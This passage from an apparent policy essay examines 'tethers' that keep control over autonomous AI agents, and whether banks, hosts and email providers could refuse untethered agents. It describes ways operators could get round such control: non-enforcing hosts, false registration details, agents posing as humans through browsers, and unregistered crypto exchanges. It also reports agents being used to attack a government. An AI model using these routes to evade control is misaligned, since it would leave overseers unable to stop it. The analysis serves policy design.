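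Attackers who want untethered agents already exist. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers found in August 2026 that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. People willing to attack a government are unlikely to leave a tether in place just because the law requires it.

### Refusal by hosts, banks and account providers

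A supporter of tethers could accept all of this and reasonably reply that most people keep the settings they are given, so a tether that is on by default would cover their agents without needing to resist attack. It could stop an agent that a firm forgot to switch off, or one whose owner had died. These cases may well be more common than deliberate misuse.

Small inconveniences can also discourage people from removing a protection, as the security risks of the Denuvo bypasses did, but only until somebody offers an easier method. Van der Sar says voices38's cracks are popular partly because they don't carry those risks.

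Outside companies could do more by refusing to serve agents without a working tether. The tether's server could issue short-lived credentials, and banks, hosting companies and email providers could demand them. If an operator deleted the tether, the agent would then lose access to services it needed.

This kind of enforcement avoids the main problem Biddle and colleagues describe, that everyone can use a crack once one person has made it. If one bank carelessly accepts untethered agents, the others can still refuse them.

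How much this helps depends on whether the agent needs a particular company or could use any of several. To move money from a customer's account, an agent has to satisfy that customer's bank, but it can rent computing power from any suitable host that doesn't enforce the rule. Suppose there are 50 suitable hosts and each independently has a 98% chance of enforcing it (all invented figures). The chance that at least one doesn't is about 64%.

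*Denuvo versus voices38* (Sobiraj, 2026) reports that Denuvo's requests to service providers failed, but Denuvo was trying to identify a person, which is harder than refusing a service. A bank can refuse an agent that has no valid credential without knowing who runs it. The operator's identity matters earlier, when somebody registers the agent. If the registrar accepts a false name and a disposable email address, as the platforms in the voices38 case apparently did, an operator can get a genuine credential and disappear.

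The larger gap, which South described, is that an agent using its owner's identity and a web browser can pass for a person. Closing it would mean asking customers to prove they are human, perhaps every time they pay. That would be a heavy burden on people who have never used an agent, and some disabled people depend on software that operates a browser for them.

Refusal also doesn't stop an agent that breaks into a system instead of opening an account. Such an agent may still have to pay for computing or turn stolen goods into money, which gives other companies a chance to stop it. Refusal should work best at banks and large cloud companies, which already check many of their customers' identities and have a lot to lose from a scandal. It will work worst at businesses that don't require customers to register, such as the cryptocurrency exchange FixedFloat.
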